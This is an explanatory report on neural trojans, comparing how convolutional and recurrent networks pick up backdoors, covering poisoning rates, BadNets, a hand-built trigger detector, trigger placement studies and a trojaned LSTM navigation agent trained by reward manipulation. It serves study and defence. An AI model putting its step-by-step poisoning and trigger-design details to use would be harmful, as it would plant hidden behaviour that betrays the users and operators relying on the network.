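# Neural trojans in convolutional and recurrent networks: how far vulnerability depends on architecture

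## What a neural trojan is, and how convolutional and recurrent networks read an input

A neural trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its owner expects on every other input. For example, a face-recognition system with a trojan might identify everyone correctly until somebody puts on a certain pair of sunglasses, and then identify that person as an employee with access to the building. Triggers can also be patches of pixels, phrases or sounds. TrojAI's *Introduction*, the opening page of a toolkit for building trojaned networks for research, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the trojan will activate during testing and arouse suspicion, and that the attacker should be able to place the trigger in the input at will.

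Most early research on trojans focused on attacking convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over their input and were the usual choice for images. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, were studied later and less often. Trojans are now often said to work best against convolutional networks. Judging that claim requires knowing how each kind of network turns an input into an answer, and how to measure how well a trojan works.

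### A trojan in numbers

Suppose a company wants a network that recognises handwritten digits. It collects 10,000 labelled images, 1,000 of each digit. An attacker with access to the collection picks 100 images of digits other than 7, paints a small white square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "7". The square is the trigger and 7 is the target class, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. (Someone who counted only the images now labelled 7 would get 100 in 1,100, or 9%, for the same attack, so it pays to check what a published rate refers to.)

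The company then trains its network in the ordinary way. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the labels. In this collection, the white square always appears with the label 7, so it is a reliable clue to the label.

The company tests the network on 2,000 new images, 200 of each digit, and it labels 1,960 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 98%. The same network trained on clean data might have scored 98.2%, a difference nobody would notice. The attacker then adds the square to the 1,800 test images that do not show a 7, and the network labels 1,710 of them as 7, so the attack success rate is 95%. Images of 7s are excluded because any decent network would label them 7 anyway.

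An attack success rate also has a floor, because a network with no trojan would still put some triggered inputs in the attacker's target class. The clean twin would mistake a few of the stamped images for 7s, say nine of them, or 0.5%. This hardly matters with ten well-separated digits. But a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is wrong 15% of the time would label around 15% of triggered negative reviews as positive with no trojan at all. A success rate of 95% on reviews is therefore slightly less impressive than 95% on digits, which makes text and image experiments awkward to compare.

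### How the trojan gets into the network

The attacker in this example changed only the data. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three opportunities for an attacker, each of which arises because someone other than the user does part of the work. The user may take training data from a third party, rent a third party's computers for training, or download a network that a third party has already trained.

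These openings give the attacker different amounts of power. Someone who can only poison the data can't control whether the victim's training picks up the pattern. Someone who runs the training can change the procedure, measure the success rate, and start again if it is too low. Someone who hands over a finished network can edit its weights directly. Wang and colleagues described one such attack, which searches for suitable weights and perturbs them without using poisoned data. Poisoning is nonetheless the most common method, according to *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (Liu, Mondal and colleagues, 2020).

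An attacker can also build the trojan into the network's architecture, meaning the design of its layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, reports that a malicious component in the architecture survives even if the user resets all the weights and retrains on clean data. This report is about a separate question, whether an architecture that nobody has tampered with picks up trojans easily.

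Experiments on convolutional and recurrent networks do not all insert the trojan in the same way. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) poisoned the data. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained a navigation agent themselves, using rewards they had designed. Success with the second method proves that a network of that type can hold a trojan. It is weaker evidence of how readily ordinary training would introduce one, which is most of what people mean when they call an architecture vulnerable.

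### Convolution and pooling

A grey-scale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products.

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small example. The image has rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8), and the filter has rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). With the filter in the top-left corner, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. Moving the filter one step to the right gives 25, and the two lower positions give 37 and 43. These four numbers form the feature map, a grid that records how strongly each part of the image matched the filter.

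The weights determine what a filter matches. A filter consisting of just 1 and −1, side by side, gives zero wherever two neighbouring pixels are equal and a non-zero value where the brightness changes, so it picks out vertical edges. Training can produce such a filter without anyone designing it. In the same chapter, a filter that starts with random weights and is trained only on images and the desired feature maps reaches weights of roughly 0.99 and −0.99 after ten rounds of adjustment. A trojan exploits this process, because training can also produce a white-square detector if the examples call for one.

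A convolutional layer normally has many filters. It adds a constant, the bias, to each sum and then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When layers are stacked, each output of a later layer depends on a larger area of the image. For example, a second 2×2 filter applied to the four numbers above would draw on all nine original pixels. This lets a network build detectors for large shapes out of detectors for small ones.

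Pooling layers often sit between these layers. They reduce several neighbouring values to one and have no weights. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. Applied in 2×2 windows to the same 3×3 image, maximum pooling gives 4, 5, 7 and 8, and average pooling gives 2, 3, 5 and 6. *Pooling*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that pooling makes the network less sensitive to exact location. For example, a 2×2 maximum can still detect the pattern if it shifts by one pixel.

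Some networks pool each feature map into a single number near the end. For example, a filter that matches the trigger might produce a 4×4 map with a value of 8 at the trigger's position and zero in the other fifteen. Maximum pooling outputs 8, wherever in the map that value is. Average pooling outputs 0.5, so the trigger still has an effect, but anything else the filter responds to also changes the average.

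There is good reason to expect trojans to work well in convolutional networks when the trigger is a small fixed patch. Filters detect small fixed patterns, the same filter covers every position, and pooling can carry the result to the output. This reasoning applies less well to a trigger that covers the whole input faintly, or to one that consists of two events far apart in a recording. It also gives no reason to think that patches work less well in other architectures.

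### The plain recurrent network

A recurrent network takes its input as a sequence, x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. Each x_t is a list of numbers that represents one word, one slice of sound or one observation. The network maintains a second list of numbers, the hidden state h_t, and updates it at every step by a fixed rule:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

W is a grid of weights for the current input, U is a grid of weights for the previous state, and b is a bias. The function tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. (The formula in *RNN*, a reference page for the widely used software library PyTorch, has two biases, which are added together and act as a single bias.) The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, however long the sequence. To classify a sentence, it can process all the words, then pass the last hidden state to an output layer.

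Information about the first word therefore passes through the update rule many times before it reaches the output layer. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, with W = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0, and its input is 1 at the first step and 0 from then on. The hidden state starts at 0.76, falls to 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 over the next three steps, and is about 0.001 by the tenth. If the first input was the trigger, almost no trace of it remains by then. Yang and colleagues call this exponential forgetting.

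This tends to happen, but it doesn't have to. With U = 2, the state in the same example would climb to about 0.96 and stay there. It is hard, though, to find such weights by training, and to have the network also discard what it has stored when it should. Training passes an error signal backwards through the steps, and this signal is also multiplied repeatedly, so over a long sequence it tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

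### The LSTM, gate by gate

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 to deal with this problem. Beside the hidden state it has a cell state, c_t, which serves as its memory. Three gates control that memory. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network computes it from the current input and the previous hidden state. In the notation of *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), with small changes, the forget gate is

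f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives the step. A value of 1 keeps all of it and a value of 0 wipes it.

The input gate has the same form with its own weights:

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)

It sets how much new content enters the memory. The content itself, the candidate, comes from the plain recurrent rule:

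g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)

The new cell state combines what survives of the old one with what the input gate admits:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

The symbol ⊙ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry. Last comes the output gate, which sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state, the only part that the rest of the network receives:

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)

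h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The important line is the one for c_t. The plain network passes the old state through a full weight matrix and a tanh at every step, while the LSTM only multiplies it by the forget gate. If that gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell state stays constant for the whole sequence. But small departures from 1 compound over many steps. A forget gate at 0.99 leaves 37% of a stored value after a hundred steps, while one at 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%.

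*Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, explains that while the output gate is near 0, a cell can accumulate information for many steps without affecting the rest of the network, then affect it abruptly once the gate opens. The chapter doesn't discuss security, but this property means that an LSTM can in principle register a trigger, store it without visible effect, and act on it much later. The navigation agent of Yang and colleagues did continue its hidden behaviour after the trigger had disappeared.

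So the equations do not show which architecture is more vulnerable. A convolutional network is built to detect a local pattern anywhere in the input, and an LSTM is built to remember that a pattern occurred. But the LSTM's memory has to survive every later step, so a trigger at the start of a long text is probably harder for it to retain than one at the end.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim about convolutional networks may come from a 2020 survey in which Liu and colleagues wrote that most trojan attacks "focus on" deep convolutional networks, and that Yang and colleagues had extended them to LSTM and recurrent networks. This accurately describes which networks researchers had been studying, but it doesn't measure where attacks succeed.

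Other papers of the period also show that trojan research concentrated on convolutional networks. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early study of how to remove trojans, covered only attacks on convolutional networks with ReLU. It named this as a limitation, because its authors knew of no thorough study of trojans in other architectures and could not be sure that their defence would work there. The 2019 paper on LSTM text classifiers called convolutional networks "the main research direction" and found that recurrent ones had received little attention. In 2022, Wang and colleagues still called visual models "the mainstream victims of Trojan attacks".

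The survey's summary describes a difference between architectures, but Yang and colleagues were contrasting tasks. They criticized earlier work for dealing with classification, where each input stands alone, and ignoring decisions that depend on a sequence of inputs. They chose an LSTM because their agent saw only its immediate surroundings and needed a memory. They did not train a convolutional network for comparison or argue that LSTMs were harder or easier to trojan.

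None of these sources tests the stronger claim, and the first results on LSTMs give it little support. The 2019 text attack reached a success rate of around 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, while clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of an unpoisoned network's. The paper concluded that the LSTM is "also vulnerable", which is as much as an experiment on one architecture can show. A direct test needs to apply the same attack to several architectures. *Can You Hear It?* (2021) did this with an inaudible trigger, which it tried on two convolutional networks and an LSTM that recognised spoken words.

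### What "more vulnerable" could mean

Even a direct test can mislead if it is unclear what "vulnerable" means, since the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

One architecture can be more vulnerable than another because the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples, or because the trojan, once in place, works on a larger share of triggered inputs. These two measures can rank architectures differently. Suppose a convolutional network reaches a success rate of 90% when the attacker alters 0.1% of the training data but never exceeds 93%, while an LSTM shows almost no effect at 0.1% but reaches 99% at 1%. The convolutional network is more vulnerable to an attacker who can poison only a few examples, and the LSTM is more vulnerable to one who can poison many. An experiment at a single poisoning rate would not show this reversal.

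The remaining meaning is that the trojan is harder to find or remove afterwards. *TrojanTime* (2025), a study of trojans in networks that classify time series, found that its defence seemed to work better on an LSTM than on convolutional networks. It suggested that one possible reason is that LSTMs are better at identifying patterns over time and hence more robust to trojans. That may be so, but the result is weak evidence for it, because a defence can work well on a network that was very easy to trojan, and may just happen to suit that network. To find out how readily each network takes up the trojan, one has to look at the attack's success rates before the defence is applied.

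### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers have complained for years that their results are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) re-created the original tests of several attacks and found that their settings were inconsistent in everything from the architecture to the choice of classes, so the published figures could not be compared fairly. *BackdoorBench* (2024) introduced a standard test suite because differences in set-up had led to "biased or even false conclusions". It ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four models, four datasets and five poisoning rates.

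A comparison of architectures must use the same data, because the number of classes and the difficulty of the task affect both the lowest and highest success rates an attack can have. It must also use the same trigger, preferably in more than one position, because a recurrent network may respond more reliably to a late trigger than an early one. The poisoning rates must be the same for each architecture and should cover a range.

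Training is harder to hold fixed, because identical settings can suit one network and work badly for another. It makes more sense to give each network the same data and a comparable amount of tuning, and to check that each does its normal job well. The comparison also needs repeated runs from different random starting weights. In *Can You Hear It?*, the larger convolutional network's clean accuracy on thirty words averaged 93.5% in one poisoned setting, with a spread of 3.6 points either way, so a two-point difference between single runs would not be meaningful there.

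A comparison between families of networks also needs more than one network from each. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) summarises an earlier study of three image networks, ResNet-50, NasNet and NasNet-Mobile, in which how well poisoning worked varied widely with the architecture, trigger pattern and regularization (the measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). All three networks are convolutional, so if results vary that much within the family, one convolutional network cannot represent the rest.

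Model size is the condition that experimenters most easily overlook. Two networks with the same number of hidden units can differ in size. With 100 inputs and 100 units, the plain recurrent rule above has 20,100 weights and biases, while the LSTM has 80,400 because it needs four such sets. A recent experiment on language models shows how much size can matter. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that one poisoning attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on GPT-2, 89.5% on LLaMA2-7B, 89.1% on Mistral-7B and 85.7% on TinyLlama-1.1B, and attributes the differences to architecture. But LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B differ by less than half a percentage point, although they belong to different families, and both have about seven billion weights. The gap is almost four percentage points between LLaMA2-7B and TinyLlama, which share a family but differ more than sixfold in size.

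## Image classifiers: how a convolutional network learns a patch trigger

Research on image trojans took much of its method from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019; first released in 2017), a study of handwritten digits and traffic signs. In its scenario, a user sends a network's design to an outside company, receives trained weights in return, and accepts the network if its clean accuracy is high enough. The company may train the network however it likes, but it can't change the design. If it could, it could easily build a trojan by combining one network that does the ordinary job, another that looks for the trigger, and a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues asked whether a single ordinary convolutional network could learn to do all of this.

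### BadNets: digits and traffic signs

Their digit network had two convolutional layers, each followed by average pooling, and then two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. Without a trojan, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They checked that the bottom-right corner was always dark in clean images, then tried two triggers there, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They added copies of training images, stamped with the trigger and falsely labeled, to the training set and retrained the network.

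With the one-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. Even in the least successful case, the network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.09% of triggered images. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and sometimes fell. They also tried a trojan that raised each digit by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. This required the network to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, but it still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

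The attacker in these experiments had a lot of power. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the trojan, and they wrote that the attack succeeded "even if" stamped images made up only 10% of the training data, which is a high poisoning rate by today's standards. But the trained filters looked much as one would expect from how convolution works. In pictures of the first layer, a few filters seemed to detect only the trigger.

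Traffic signs are harder to classify because they appear at many sizes and angles in pictures from a car's camera. The researchers used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects with convolutional layers and then classifies them. They trained it on 8,612 pictures of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the trojan was meant to make the network label stop signs as speed limits. It did so for 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

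The trojaned networks had an average clean accuracy of between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 84.7% with the flower trigger and to 76.3% with the bomb trigger. A user who checked each class separately might well have noticed the drop.

In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger sticker was present. The first layer had no filters devoted to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggested that the networks built up their detector over several layers because the sticker, like the signs, appeared at different sizes and angles. Defences such as Fine-Pruning later used this separation between trigger units and the rest.

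The researchers also tested how much of the trojan would survive if somebody adapted the network to another country's signs. They took a trojaned American network, kept its convolutional layers, and trained new fully connected layers on clean pictures of five classes of Swedish signs. People often adapt image networks this way because the convolutional layers detect shapes useful for many tasks and take a long time to train. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network made from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points when the American network was trojaned and by 2.5 points when it was clean. An attacker who amplified the trigger units twentyfold before handing the network over could reduce accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, though accuracy on clean signs also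 fell to 68.3%.

The detector survived, but the user had replaced the layers that linked it to the attacker's chosen class. The trigger therefore caused errors in general, and the attacker could no longer choose which ones.

### A trojan without the training data

Gu and colleagues controlled the training from the start and made a network learn to detect a given trigger. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), started from a trained network, had none of its training data, and made a trigger for a detector the network already had. They chose an outline for the trigger, such as a logo, and a unit inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it. Then they adjusted the colours within the outline until that unit responded strongly. In one face-recognition example, the unit's value rose from 0 to 107.

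To get images for retraining the network, the researchers took a neutral starting image for each class and adjusted it until the network confidently assigned it to that class. Most of the images looked nothing like the people or objects they represented, but they still worked for retraining. The researchers then retrained the later layers on these images, with and without the trigger, and gave the triggered ones the target label. On a laptop, the whole process took between two hours and three and a half days, depending on the network.

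Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five applications. The results below are given separately for the test data that came with each network and for similar data collected elsewhere.

| Application | Type of network | Success, original data | Success, outside data | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Convolutional | 95.5% | 100% | 2.6 points |
| Speech recognition | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 3 points |
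| Age estimation | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Attitude of a sentence | Convolutional | 90.8% | 88.6% | 3.5 points |
| Driving in a simulator | Not stated | Steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 | Not tested | None |

At least four of the five networks were convolutional, including those for speech and text. The speech network received a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, and treated it as an image. The sentence network slid its filters along the words. Although the study covered a wide range of tasks, the architectures hardly varied, so it can't show whether a recurrent network would have been harder to attack in the same way.

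When the researchers varied the trigger's shape on the face network, a compact logo succeeded on 95.5% of faces from the original data and a square on 86.8%, but a watermark spread across the whole picture succeeded on only 59.1%. They attributed the watermark's lower rate to max pooling, because a thinly spread trigger is less likely to produce the strongest response in a region. On faces from outside the original data, however, all three shapes worked every time. The watermark seems to have failed only where it had to override a correct answer that the network had learned well.

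A network with no filters or pooling can hold a trojan, as Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) showed in *Neural Trojans*. They tested a fully connected network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit image, 300 hidden units and 10 outputs. Their trigger was an entire picture, a 4 in a printed font, whereas the ordinary training digits were handwritten. They added 864 printed 4s to 60,000 normal images, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%, and trained ten networks, one for each possible target class. One of these had 4, the correct label, as its target, so it was hardly an attack. On average the trojan worked on 99.2% of new printed 4s, and clean accuracy was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a clean network. Since the trigger was not a patch, the experiment doesn't show how well such a network learns patches.

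### A trigger detector built by hand

One can write down the weights of a trojan in a convolutional network without any training, which makes convolution's role clearer. Let the trigger be a 3×3 checkerboard of five white pixels (1) and four black ones (0), with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The filter has a weight of +1 at each white position and −1 at each black one, and its bias is −4.

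Suppose the filter lies over some patch of a black-and-white image. If w is the number of white pixels under the +1 weights and b is the number under the −1 weights, the output is

w − b − 4

For the trigger, w is 5 and b is 0, so the output is 1. Changing any pixel either lowers w or raises b, so the output after ReLU is 0. An entirely white patch, for example, gives 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which ReLU changes to 0. The filter responds to exactly one of the 512 possible black-and-white patches of this size.

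On a 28×28 image the filter has 26×26 = 676 positions. Maximum pooling over all of them gives 1 if the trigger is anywhere in the image and 0 if it isn't. A final weight of 20 connects the pooled output to the target class, adding 20 points to that class's score when the trigger is present and nothing when it is absent. If no other class ever scores more than 10 points above the target class, this is always enough to make the target class win. The attack success rate is then 100%, and clean accuracy doesn't change unless the checkerboard occurs naturally. The trojan consists of eleven numbers: nine filter weights, a bias and the final weight.

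The filter tolerates slightly more variation in grey-scale images. If the white pixels darken to 1 − e and the black pixels brighten to e, the output is 1 − 9e, which stays positive until e reaches one ninth.

This example supports the best argument that convolution helps a network learn a trojan. Because the network applies the same filters across the whole image and pools their outputs, a poisoned image with the trigger in one corner also teaches it to detect the trigger in the other corners. The trigger is also easier to recognise than the object, because the checkerboard is the same in every poisoned image, while people write 7 in many ways.

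But the ease of recognising the trigger does not depend on convolution. An identical pattern is a reliable clue for any network that can detect it. Shared filters help only if the trigger moves, and in most early experiments it didn't. A fully connected network can detect a checkerboard in the bottom-right corner with a single hidden unit that has the same nine weights on the nine corner pixels, the same bias, and zero weights everywhere else. One positive weight would have been enough to detect the one-pixel trigger in *BadNets*, because that pixel was dark in every clean image.

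If convolution gives the attacker an advantage, it should appear when the trigger moves from image to image. The fully connected network would need to learn the trigger separately at each of the 676 positions, and 100 poisoned images could cover at most 100 of them. A convolutional network could in principle learn the pattern once for all positions.

### What happens when the trigger moves

Whether a convolutional network ignores a trigger's position depends on the layers after the filters. In the hand-built example, maximum pooling covered the whole image. Many networks instead flatten the final feature map into one long list, and each entry has its own weights to the next layer. Suppose the example did this, and every poisoned image had the checkerboard in the bottom-right corner. Training would strengthen the weight for that entry, but the trigger would not cause changes to the other 675.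 If the trigger then moved by one pixel, the filter would still output 1, but at an entry that training had not connected to the target class.

The digit network of Gu and colleagues was of this kind. It used average pooling over 2×2 windows, then flattened the resulting 4×4 grid for each of its 32 filters. It therefore lacked both the max pooling and the position invariance that the argument relies on, yet its trojans still worked more than 99% of the time.

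Global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, removes information about position but also dilutes the trigger's signal. In the hand-built example, the signal would shrink from 1 to about 0.0015. Averaging should therefore make a trojan work in more places in the image, but less reliably.

Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, tested how global average pooling affects a backdoor when the trigger moves, using images, speech and text. They built each network in two versions, one with global average pooling and one that flattened its feature maps, and trained each version ten times. They kept the trigger in the same place during training, then tested it both there and elsewhere.

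The hypothesis held in a large speech network, where the trigger was a short 7 kHz tone at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. The flattening version responded only when the tone was in the same position as in training, while the averaging version responded to it anywhere. In a smaller speech network with thirty classes of words, the attack failed completely with averaging, even when the tone was in its original position. Switching to averaging also removed 92% of that network's weights, so the averaging itself may not have caused the failure. Koffas and colleagues thought that the small network no longer had enough capacity to learn from a few poisoned recordings.

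Two of the three text networks behaved much as expected from the arithmetic. Averaging made a five-word trigger almost equally effective in every position, but its success rate was at most 65%. Poisoning more data or letting the network overfit raised the rate to 85%. The third text network, like the hand-built example, took the maximum of each filter's responses over the whole review, and the trigger's position made no difference in either version.

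The hypothesis mostly failed on images. Koffas and colleagues poisoned 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an 8×8 patch with a random pattern. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when the patch was in its training position. In other positions the success rate reached 33% in three cases and was otherwise lower, and poisoning far more images hardly raised it. The later filters, which cover large areas, may have learned the patch together with its surroundings. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image, and a filter that covers both the patch and part of the border will match in only one corner. Koffas and colleagues suggested instead that deeper networks discard spatial information before the averaging layer, but this is less likely, because a network with no information about position should respond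 equally to the patch everywhere.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found the same sensitivity on the same photographs in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, with a 3×3 trigger in the bottom-right corner and a poisoning rate of 25%. The attack success rate was 100% with the trigger in that corner, but fell below 50% when they moved the trigger by two or three pixels. Flipping the image from left to right reduced the rate to about 1%.

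The researchers then randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images before training, so that the trigger appeared in various places and at slightly different sizes. The success rate was now 100% on both networks under the same flips and shrinking. The architectures had not changed, so the trojan's tolerance of movement came from the training examples. Shared filters probably made this tolerance easier to learn, but neither Li and colleagues nor Koffas and colleagues trained a fully connected network for comparison. Their experiments therefore don't measure how much convolution helps a network recognize a trigger that moves.

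### One patch attack on four convolutional networks

The argument also relies on a trigger being easy to recognise. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK* that how easily a network recognises a trigger depends on the trigger's size, colour and position, and on which convolutional network is under attack. They put square patches into images from three public datasets and trained four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. They repeated each experiment five times.

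VGG was usually the easiest to trojan and AlexNet the hardest. Small differences in the trigger could matter as much as the choice of network. In one setting with a 1% poisoning rate, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. Black patches in the corners of digit images worked poorly because those corners were already black. In the digit and CIFAR-10 images, small patches worked worse in the middle, where they overlapped the object. In TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, small patches worked well only in the middle.

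Abad and colleagues thought that VGG's greater capacity made it more vulnerable, since it had the most neurons of the four networks. They were less sure about AlexNet, but suspected that the placement of dropout, which switches off random units during training, might matter. AlexNet's final layers are otherwise almost the same as VGG's.

The set-up limits what can be concluded about architectures in general. The networks were pretrained on another large image collection, and in three of them the researchers kept nearly all the weights fixed. They were therefore mostly testing whether existing filters responded to a square patch, more than whether a network could learn a new filter for it. Under these conditions the trojan's success rate in AlexNet was near 0%, so they retrained more of its layers than in the other networks. Even then, AlexNet's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was only 22%,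 against 84% for ResNet. Still, the study is further evidence that results from one convolutional network can't be assumed to hold for others.

### Why images came first

If convolution explains less than it seems to, early research may have concentrated on convolutional networks for practical reasons. Abad and colleagues call image classification with poisoned data the most common setting for trojan research. Its standard datasets are free, small and already labelled. The digit collection has 70,000 images and CIFAR-10 has 60,000, so a researcher can train many trojaned networks with little computing power and compare the results with those of other studies.

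Image triggers are also easy to show. A reader can see that a yellow square on a stop sign shouldn't make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign, and a researcher can test the trigger physically with a sticker and a camera. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can gradually make a patch fainter or adjust its colours, as Liu, Ma and colleagues did, and measure the effect of each change. An attacker can't adjust a word gradually, and replacing it may make the sentence ungrammatical.

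Finally, people were already sharing trained image networks. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of trained networks, it held 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file hasn't changed. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Image networks were therefore a realistic target as well as a convenient one. But all these reasons concern researchers and their materials, and would apply even if convolutional networks were no easier to trojan than others.

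### Image trojans in 2026

Attacks on image networks have since come to need far fewer poisoned images. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) attacked three convolutional networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-13, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which is five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Success rates ranged from 94.3% to 100% across three datasets, including cases where the attackers designed the trigger on a different network from the victim's.

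Their method changes the boundary between classes. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the features of images in the same class tend to form a cluster. Few images lie in the gaps between clusters, so the training data has little influence on where the boundary falls there. The attackers use a separate network to design a faint pattern that moves any image's features into such a gap. A handful of poisoned examples is then enough to make the victim's network assign that part of the gap to the target class. Most normal images lie elsewhere and keep their labels.

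The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. This is fair for most of its CIFAR-10 results, where the largest drop was 1.9 points, but on TinyImageNet accuracy fell by 2.2 to 7.6 points, which an attentive user could notice.

In comparing their method with older attacks, Feng and colleagues list 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which the *BadNets* attack exceeds 90% success, but that minimum depends heavily on the trigger. Koffas and colleagues had reached 90% on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, around 0.2%, using a patch that covered a sixteenth of the picture. The new method still did much better than the older attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, where it reached 99.0% success and the next best, a 2023 attack called Narcissus, reached 39.1%.

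The new trigger is a faint pattern blended into the entire image. No small filter can recognise it in one place, so local detectors and pooling do not explain its success. The same attack worked well on vision transformers, which do not depend on convolution.

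## A navigation agent: how an LSTM remembers a trigger after it has gone

A trojan in an image classifier affects only the images that contain the trigger. If somebody peels the yellow sticker off the stop sign, the network classifies the next image correctly, because it processes each image separately. A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one input to the next, so a trigger could still affect its output long after disappearing. Yang and colleagues at GE Research demonstrated this in 2019. As far as they knew, they were the first to trojan an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions in an environment that responds to them.

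### The grid and the trigger

The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid and has to reach the top right corner without falling into holes, which change position in each trial. It can see only the 3×3 block of squares around it. The attacker wants it to go to the top left corner instead, and the trigger is an orange patch that appears in this block for a single step.

In one example, the same agent crosses the same grid twice. With no patch, it heads north-east to the user's corner. In the other run, the patch appears at step 12 and is gone by step 13, and the agent turns north-west and continues to the attacker's corner.

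The narrow window makes this a good test of memory. In the middle of an empty stretch, the squares look the same whichever corner the agent is heading for, so it can't infer its goal from its surroundings and has to store it internally.

The attacker in this scenario trains agents for other people or uploads them to a model-sharing site. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not add a visible switch to the architecture, because the user might notice it. An LSTM agent doesn't need one, because it already has a memory that it uses to keep track of where it has been, and the attacker can train the agent to also remember whether the patch has appeared. The researchers also suggested more elaborate versions, such as a second trigger that returns the agent to normal, or a delay between the trigger and the change in behaviour.

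### Two environments with different rewards

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. In the image experiments, the attacker changed labels. Here nobody labels the correct move at each step, so Yang and colleagues changed the rewards instead.

They built two versions of the grid. In the normal environment, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the user's corner and lost 1 point for falling into a hole or going to the wrong place. In the trojan environment, the orange patch appeared at a random step. The user's rewards applied before that step, and the attacker's for the rest of the episode. An agent that ignored the patch, or forgot it on the way, would finish in the wrong corner and lose a point.

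At the start of each episode, the training program picked one of these environments at random. The probability of picking the trojan environment was

0.5 + (score in the normal environment) − (score in the trojan environment)

For example, if the agent scored 0.9 in the normal environment and 0.6 in the trojan one, the program would pick the trojan environment 80% of the time. Once the scores were equal, it would pick each environment half the time. This stopped the agent from mastering one goal but not the other, which can happen because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The researchers also started with small, simple grids and gradually moved to harder ones.

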